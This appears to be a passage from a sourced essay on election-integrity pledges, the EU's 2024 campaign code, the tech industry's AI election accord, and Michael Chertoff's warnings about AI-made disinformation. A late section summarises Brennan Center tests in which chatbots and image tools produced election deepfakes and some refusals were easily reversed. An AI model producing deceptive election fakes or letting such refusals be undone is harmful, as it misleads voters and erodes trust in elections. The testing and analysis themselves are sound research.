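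Parties' attitudes to such pledges can change, though. When the Social Democrat Martin Schulz called for a fairness agreement in Germany's 2017 campaign, the secretary general of the Christian Democrats dismissed it as a "cheap PR stunt". Four years later, every large party in parliament except the AfD published a pledge, including the Christian Democrats.

### The European code of 2024

On 12 December 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, encouraged parties to adopt pledges and codes of conduct, in wording that closely resembled the 2019 pledge. Its *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2023/2829* (2023) asks parties to refrain from using "falsified, fabricated, doxed or stolen data or material", the pledge's four adjectives in the same order. It also asks for "active steps" on cybersecurity and describes parties as "on the front lines of election integrity", a phrase also used in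 the pledge's introduction.

The Recommendation's drafters probably knew the pledge, or both texts drew on a common source, but no document establishes either. Its passages on pledges do not credit the Transatlantic Commission, and International IDEA's *Driving ethical campaign standards for 2024 European elections* traces them to the institute's own work with the European Commission in 2023.

International IDEA then led the drafting of a code with all ten European political parties, the umbrella groups to which national parties belong. The parties signed it on 9 April 2024. The *Code of Conduct for the 2024 European Parliament Elections* (2024) names the Recommendation and the Dutch code as its sources and does not mention the pledge. A month later Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, welcomed the code in a speech at the Copenhagen Democracy Summit. The Transatlantic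 Commission's parent foundation hosts the summit, but this doesn't show that the code came from the pledge.

The code's 14 commitments closed several of the pledge's gaps. It covers fakes, made with or without AI, of officials and "any electoral stakeholder" as well as candidates. Parties may use AI-generated content only if they label it clearly, and the code encourages watermarks and provenance signals, which are technical records of where a file came from. It rules out fake accounts as well as bots that manipulate voters. Signatories also agreed to remove offending content, cooperate with independent observers and hold a review after the election. The code remained voluntary and carried no penalties.

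All ten European parties signed the code, including the nationalist Identity and Democracy Party and the European Conservatives and Reformists, which partly answers the complaint that codes attract only the well behaved. The European Conservative's *Brussels Fears "Disinformation" Campaign Before EU Elections* (2024) objected that key terms were vague and voiced suspicion that Brussels meant to pursue "sovereigntists". The complaint about vagueness is partly justified. Parties promised not to amplify narratives led by outside actors, especially those that seek "to erode European values and principles", and the code does not say which narratives those are. But the code gave Brussels no new power to punish anyone for breaking it.

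The larger weakness was that national parties run most of the campaigning in European elections, and International IDEA lists only seven that signed the code: three from Finland and one each from Germany, Denmark, Ireland and Sweden. Civil society groups, researchers and fact-checkers found at least 131 instances of undeclared AI-generated content during the campaign. The European Commission links them particularly to five national parties in France, Belgium and Italy. None of the seven listed signatories is from those countries. If the five belonged to European parties that had signed, those parties had promised only to encourage them to follow the code.

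The European Commission concluded overall that parties had shown "differing levels of adherence". Some made further pledges or carried out reviews after the election. The 131 cases show that outsiders can check a specific promise, such as one to label AI content, even when no body enforces the code.

### The technology companies' accord

Technology companies signed their own accord at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, five years to the day after the pledge was launched. Twenty companies signed at first, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, and the number later rose to 27. The image generator Midjourney did not sign. The accord covers what companies build and host, which the candidates' pledge could not cover.

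The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers convincing AI-made audio, video and images that deceptively fake candidates, election officials or other key figures, or that mislead voters about when, where and how to vote. It leaves out AI-written text, as well as models meant for research or mainly for business customers. The eight commitments ran only through 2024 and used cautious verbs, with companies "seeking to" detect deceptive content and "working toward" attaching machine-readable information to their models' output.

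O'Brien and Swenson (2024) pointed out in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* that the companies did not promise to ban or remove deepfakes. Nick Clegg, an original member of the commission and by then Meta's president of global affairs, said the accord was not meant to "impose a straitjacket on everybody". O'Brien and Swenson thought its vagueness had probably helped win over such a varied group of companies.

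A year later the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, examined the companies' reports on their own compliance. The companies had three chances to report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update for the accord's website that September and a request from the Brennan Center in December. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) found that 85 per cent gave Warner some information, but fewer than half used either of the other opportunities. On average, companies addressed 66.4 per cent of the eight commitments. Only six responded all three times: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

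The answers also varied in quality. Google detailed its media literacy work and a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no specific mechanism.

These figures measure what companies reported, not what they did. Some companies may have exaggerated, and others may have done a good deal without reporting it. The Brennan Center accepted the claims without verifying them and had little choice, because the accord provided neither common measures nor an independent audit. The Brennan Center recommended that signatories to any future accord pay into a common fund for audits, supervised by independent experts. It also argued that voluntary promises could not replace enforceable rules.

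## Chertoff's warnings about generative AI and what elections have shown since

On 6 November 2023, Chertoff submitted a written statement on elections to the US Senate's AI forum. He wrote it in his own name and mentioned the commission only in a disclosure at the end. By then the worry had grown beyond fake video, because generative AI (systems that produce new text, images, audio or video on request) could also write the posts.

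Chertoff (2023), in *AI Forum statement by Michael Chertoff*, conceded that dirty campaigning is old, citing the "notoriously toxic" contest of 1800 between John Adams and Thomas Jefferson. He listed four tactics from recent elections: stealing confidential information, making false attacks on candidates, misleading people about how influential figures plan to vote, and attacking the legitimacy of the process. He claimed that AI could magnify all of this.

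### Three classes of risk

Chertoff sorted the risks of AI into three classes: attackers using AI as a tool, attackers targeting AI systems themselves, and people causing harm with AI unintentionally. He thought all three affected elections, but he discussed some in more detail than others.

Most of the statement is about AI as a tool. Chertoff described a caller who cloned an employee's voice to break into the technology company Retool, and a chatbot that impersonated Social Security claimants to divert their monthly payments. He acknowledged that neither case involved an election. He also cited a *Foreign Affairs* article about language models that had learned to persuade players of a game to partner with them, and suggested that such models could be trained to turn voters against a candidate. He understated how big a step that is, because a player choosing a partner in a game has no party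 loyalty to overcome.

As a more mundane example of unintended harm, he pointed to the algorithms that some election officials use to remove names from voter rolls and check signatures on absentee ballots. These help prevent fraud, but if badly supervised, they can disenfranchise legitimate voters. He said very little about attacks on AI systems themselves. His closest remark was that people were already wording their requests to get around the usage rules of generative AI services.

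Chertoff was most concerned that an attacker would break into a system, fill it with disinformation and then send that material to carefully chosen people. A false notice about polling hours is much more convincing if it comes from the county's real website. He described a case from 2020 that is a partial precedent. According to US prosecutors, two Iranians took voter records from a state election website and joined in a campaign of emails telling voters to vote for Trump or face physical injury. The Iranians planted nothing in the system, and the case as he described it involved no generative AI.

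In a footnote, he set aside artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) as "rather further in the future", so his warnings concern tools that already existed in 2023.

### His remedies and his link to Truepic

Chertoff proposed a long list of remedies, of which these were the main ones:

- **Provenance systems and watermarks**, to help establish whether a piece of content was legitimately created.
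- **Disclosure by campaigns** when they simulate images with AI or use it to target messages. He also wanted organisations that hold personal data in bulk to disclose whether anyone analyses it with AI.
- **Identity checks.** For voter registration he suggested tests that the applicant is a living person, and checks of identity documents against the issuer's records. He was more cautious about social media, where anonymity protects free speech, and asked Congress to study the pros and cons.
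- **Government-funded research on detection.** He thought detectors had kept up so far but might soon fall behind.
- **A human making the final decision** wherever AI supports an important one.
- **International norms**, because a domestic law against deepfakes would not deter a determined foreign state.

He disclosed that he advised Truepic, which works on content provenance, and that his consultancy, the Chertoff Group, worked with companies interested in AI. He therefore had a business connection to the first remedy he listed for deepfakes. Baker McKenzie's *Global* lists Truepic among the signatories of the technology companies' accord of February 2024. This connection is no reason to reject provenance systems, which the European parties' code also encouraged, and Chertoff claimed only that they could play "a potentially significant role". When he recommended similar technology at Columbia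 University the following March, neither he nor the moderator mentioned Truepic.

### The Newsweek article and the Columbia panel

On 11 January 2024 Chertoff and Rasmussen published an article in Newsweek as co-founders of the commission. They argued that language models such as ChatGPT "democratize" the methods of 2016 by making them cheaper, easier and more widely available. The result would be "election meddling on steroids", according to the extracts in the Chertoff Group's *AI deep fakes threaten fair elections in 2024*. They expected more disinformation, aimed at narrower groups, and bots that would be harder to detect. (Such bots are a problem for the commission's own tracking tool, since an operator with a language model can run many accounts that each post too seldom to count as bots.) They also considered democracies poorly prepared for an "AI-enabled onslaught waiting to be unleashed".

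Chertoff explained the point about targeting at Columbia on 28 March 2024, on a panel that Hillary Clinton moderated. In the past, he said, an incendiary message won over some people and repelled others, which limited how extreme a public statement could be. AI removes that limit, he argued, because a sender can tailor a message to each recipient without anyone else seeing it. The message can also appear to come from someone the recipient trusts, and the sender can do this millions of times. He called AI a much more effective weapon for "information warfare", although in 2018 he had been reluctant to use the word "warfare" for any of this.

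Chertoff considered fake videos of election rigging a greater danger than any attempt to help or hurt a candidate. Many Americans had already heard from a defeated candidate, whom he declined to name, that an election was rigged. If they now saw persuasive videos of rigging, he said, it would be "like pouring gasoline on a fire", and the country could have another January 6th. In this comparison, a fake would add to distrust that politicians had already created without AI.

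In the transcript published by Aspen Digital, he also worried about the reverse, that people who have heard a great deal about deepfakes may dismiss real evidence of wrongdoing as fake. This would let corrupt leaders do as they like. By that reasoning, warnings about deepfakes, including his own, can add to the problem.

### How common fakes have become

AI fakes had appeared in several campaigns by the time Chertoff spoke. Shortly before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which the leader of the Progressive Slovakia party seemed to plan to rig the election and raise the tax on beer. In January 2024, some Democrats in New Hampshire received automated calls in Joe Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the primary, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The state's attorney general traced the calls to two companies in Texas, according to the Chertoff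 Group's *AI-generated disinformation could threaten the 2024 elections*. In Indonesia, a video showed the dictator Suharto, who had been dead for 16 years, urging people to vote.

The onslaught did not come that year, at least not in a form researchers could see. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) held an event called *Has the AI Election Threat Materialized?* shortly before the US vote. It started from the observation that there had been no deluge of deepfakes and that people had quickly spotted and debunked most of those that appeared. Clint Watts, who leads Microsoft's threat analysis centre, had predicted much the same at Columbia. His team had found that the most effective recent Russian technique was putting a real news organisation's logo on a picture, which could bring millions of shares or views. Deepfake videos about Russia, Ukraine and some elections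 had not spread widely.

By late 2026 fakes were a normal part of campaigns. In *Deepfakes Are Dominating Global Elections, and Regulation Is Playing Catch-Up*, Badgi (2026) describes them as increasingly prevalent worldwide and finds that governments are struggling to separate political expression from deception. But fakes can be prevalent across campaigns even if the typical voter sees few of them. The UK's elections regulator, the Electoral Commission, used AI software to scan about three million posts around the local elections of May 2026. The software flagged 147, and staff judged ten of them seriously misleading, or about one in every 300,000 posts scanned. That count excludes anything the software missed and anything in private messages.

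The forecast about language models has held up better than the one about an onslaught. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were using ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles. The operatives had tried to place almost 100 of these stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and legitimate outlets published some of them. Chertoff had described in 2018 how mainstream media amplify planted stories. Using ChatGPT to create both the stories and their supposed authors saved the sort of labour that he and Rasmussen had in mind, though it isn't clear how much of the material concerned elections.

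### Whether fakes change votes

A year after the technology companies signed their accord, the Brennan Center said there was "no direct evidence" that AI-generated disinformation had changed the outcome of any major election. This does not mean it had no effect, since a fake can move some votes without changing who wins.

People on the other side most often cite Slovakia. The Institute of Global Politics' *IGP and Aspen Digital Summit Addresses Threat of AI on Global Elections* (2024) describes AI as "successfully used to manipulate the vote" there, on the grounds that the recording went viral and the candidate then lost to a pro-Russian opponent. As with the commission's claim about Macedonia in 2018, this evidence doesn't show how many people changed their vote.

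During Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a fake video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that the election was cancelled and that she was withdrawing, and it urged her supporters not to vote. She won. Ball (2026), in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*, quotes Vijay Rangarajan, the Electoral Commission's chief executive, as saying that a similar fake in Britain "will move a significant amount of votes". Connolly's victory doesn't refute him, since the video may still have lost her some votes, but no measurement supports his prediction either.

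The Irish and New Hampshire fakes both aimed to keep people from voting, which did not require changing anyone's opinion of a candidate. A voter only has to believe such a message for a day. It is also easier to disprove than a rumour about someone's character, though the correction has to arrive before the polls close. Neither fake seems to have required the kind of break-in Chertoff feared most.

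Watts said at Columbia that crowds on public platforms are fairly good at exposing a fake, whereas people who receive something privately tend to believe things they otherwise wouldn't. He worried most about audio, which is easier to fake than video and gives the listener fewer clues, and about fakes of little-known people such as local election workers. If he is right, the fakes that researchers can find and count are the less dangerous ones. The lack of evidence from 2024 counts heavily against the idea that a spectacular public deepfake would decide a major election, but it counts much less against the danger of the individually tailored messages Chertoff described.

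### Whether fakes erode trust

The Brennan Center argued that a focus on results misses a deeper harm, because AI was already "eroding the information ecosystem". It cited fake robocalls and misinformation campaigns that used chatbots. These examples show that people tried to deceive voters, but showing erosion would require measuring trust before and after, and separating the effect of AI from everything else that lowers trust.

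In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Larry Norden, who runs the Brennan Center's elections programme. Norden treated AI as one of several problems in the US election information environment, along with conspiracy theories on social media, the loss of traditional gatekeepers, and the many falsehoods about elections that the president and his administration repeated. He also said that election security had improved vastly since 2016. If Norden is right, public confidence has fallen while security has improved, and a politician with a large audience can do more damage than a forged video.

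This fits Chertoff's image of gasoline and a fire fairly well, but his specific scenario was not tested in 2024. Trump, who had refused to accept his defeat in 2020, won, so there was no campaign by the losing side that fake videos of rigging could have added much to. The fear that people would dismiss real evidence as fake is also plausible, but testing it would require showing people genuine footage and seeing whether earlier warnings about deepfakes made them doubt it. Neither Chertoff nor the Brennan Center offered such evidence.

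### Chatbots before the 2026 midterms

Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center tested how easily anyone could make the videos and pictures Chertoff had described. Ahmed, one of the testers, reported the results in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026).

They first gave six chatbots false claims about elections, drawn from the profiles and posts of people who deny election results. All six declined to endorse the claims, even when pressed, but they made some factual errors. Anthropic's Claude, for example, rejected the idea that one bribed worker could rig an election but wrongly stated that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

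The results were much worse for images, audio and video. Every tool the testers tried produced convincing false content, including a depiction of a person stuffing a stack of ballots into a drop box and a fake federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. When the testers asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic, most answered incorrectly, even about images they had made themselves.

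Some refusals were also easy to undo. Runway, a video and image generator, replaced the ballots in one requested scene with ordinary mail, but Google's Gemini put the ballots back when the testers asked. When asked about its limits, Grok replied that its list of disallowed activities did not include election disinformation. Chatbots are poor sources on their own rules, but this answer was consistent with what the testers saw.

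When the testers tried again in October, ChatGPT responded to requests for scenes of election fraud with cartoons, whereas before it had sometimes made realistic fakes. Two other products had become more permissive. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although it garbled some of the text.

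These tests support the claim that AI has made fakes cheap and widely available. The kind of fake that Rasmussen described in 2018 as made in a living room can now be made with just a phone. The tests do not show what voters saw before the midterms on 3 November, because the testers made the pictures themselves and Ahmed was writing eleven days before the vote.

### His remedies in practice

Chertoff told the Columbia audience about marking genuine video with an encrypted code when it is created, so that anyone can check it. He called this watermarking, but it is closer to a provenance system. Marking genuine footage does not depend on the forger's cooperation, while a mark that identifies AI content works only if the maker of the fake uses a tool that adds it and nobody removes it. It would also help with Chertoff's worry about real evidence, because a witness could prove that a clip was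 authentic. But until most cameras and websites support the system, plenty of genuine footage will carry no mark, and viewers can't treat a missing mark as a sign of forgery.

California has since made part of this compulsory. Its AI Transparency Act requires companies to attach provenance data to the images they generate and to offer the public free detection tools. After the law took effect, the Brennan Center tested chatbots again and found that they still failed to spot AI-generated images. Chatbots are not dedicated detectors, but many voters will use them to check images.

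Rules requiring campaigns to disclose their use of AI have advanced mainly in the states. Dara Lindenbaum of the Federal Election Commission, who sat on the same panel as Chertoff, said the law let her agency act at most against a candidate who misrepresented another candidate. That would exclude fakes made by foreign governments and fakes of election officials. Michigan had begun to require disclaimers on political advertisements made with AI. Such rules suit campaigns that want to obey the law, but the people behind the Connolly video or the Biden calls would presumably have ignored them.

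The UK's Electoral Commission is developing the system that comes closest to Chertoff's combination of detection and human judgement. Software scans posts as they appear, staff review what it flags, and the regulator then warns the candidate or party, ideally within three hours of the first posting. Rangarajan chose that limit because a fake takes roughly that long to go viral. The search for the culprit comes later, since an investigation usually outlasts the campaign. The regulator concentrates on falsehoods that could undermine the running of the election and stays out of ordinary disputes between candidates.

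In the May pilot, staff set aside 137 of the 147 flagged posts, which shows why a human should make the final decision. The published figures do not cover how many fakes the software missed or whether warnings went out within three hours. Rangarajan doubts that his agency is the right place for large-scale monitoring. By his count, the agency also faces 30,000 to 40,000 cyberattacks a month, so Chertoff was right to treat intrusion and disinformation as problems for the same institutions.

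At Columbia, Chertoff also called for federal and state governments, companies and the public to warn one another when a wave of disinformation was coming. Some states had sued to stop the federal government from passing such warnings to platforms, arguing that this was censorship. Chertoff called that argument "nonsense". He was too dismissive, because a warning about a foreign campaign gives a platform information but can also pressure it to remove lawful speech when the warning comes from an official with power over the company. The British system reduces this problem by sending its first warning to the candidate.

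The United States has moved away from what Chertoff recommended. Norden said in August 2026 that the federal government had withdrawn from information sharing on elections and had ended much of the training and free help that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency used to give election officials. The agency is part of the department Chertoff once led. Norden added that many officials would now refuse federal help even if it returned, because they no longer trust the source. State officials had told Hendrix that the states had filled enough of the gap to be ready for the midterms.

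The European Union has gone the other way. In November 2025 the European Commission presented its *European Democracy Shield* (2025), a set of measures on the integrity of information, free elections and media, and public resilience. It includes a centre where member states can share information. The centre was in place by April 2026, when TEPSA's *The European Centre for Democratic Resilience* (2026) warned that illiberal governments might co-opt it. The centre helps potential victims of interference cooperate, but it cannot by itself create the international norms Chertoff wanted, which were meant to restrain the states that interfere.

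### The commission since 2020

There is little record of the commission from this later period. Its last known activity was work on the pledge for Georgia and France in 2020 and 2021. In December 2021 the Atlantic Council still described the Alliance of Democracies Foundation as the commission's convener.

After that, the commission appears mostly in descriptions of its founders. Chertoff listed it in November 2023 among the efforts in which he "is involved", and he and Rasmussen used its name in Newsweek two months later. There are no known meetings, studies or statements by the commission as a body after 2021.

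The Alliance of Democracies Foundation's *Annual report 2024* (2025) lists the Copenhagen summit, a programme on business and technology, and the building of an alliance of democracies as its three core initiatives. The commission is not among them, although its founders had just warned about that year's elections. The foundation's home page listed the same three initiatives in July 2026. The second day of the 2024 summit dealt with technology and democracy, with a particular focus on elections, AI and deepfakes, so the foundation seems to have absorbed the commission's theme into its summit.

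The commission was probably dormant by 2024, but no announcement of its closure has come to light, and a small private body can meet without publishing anything.
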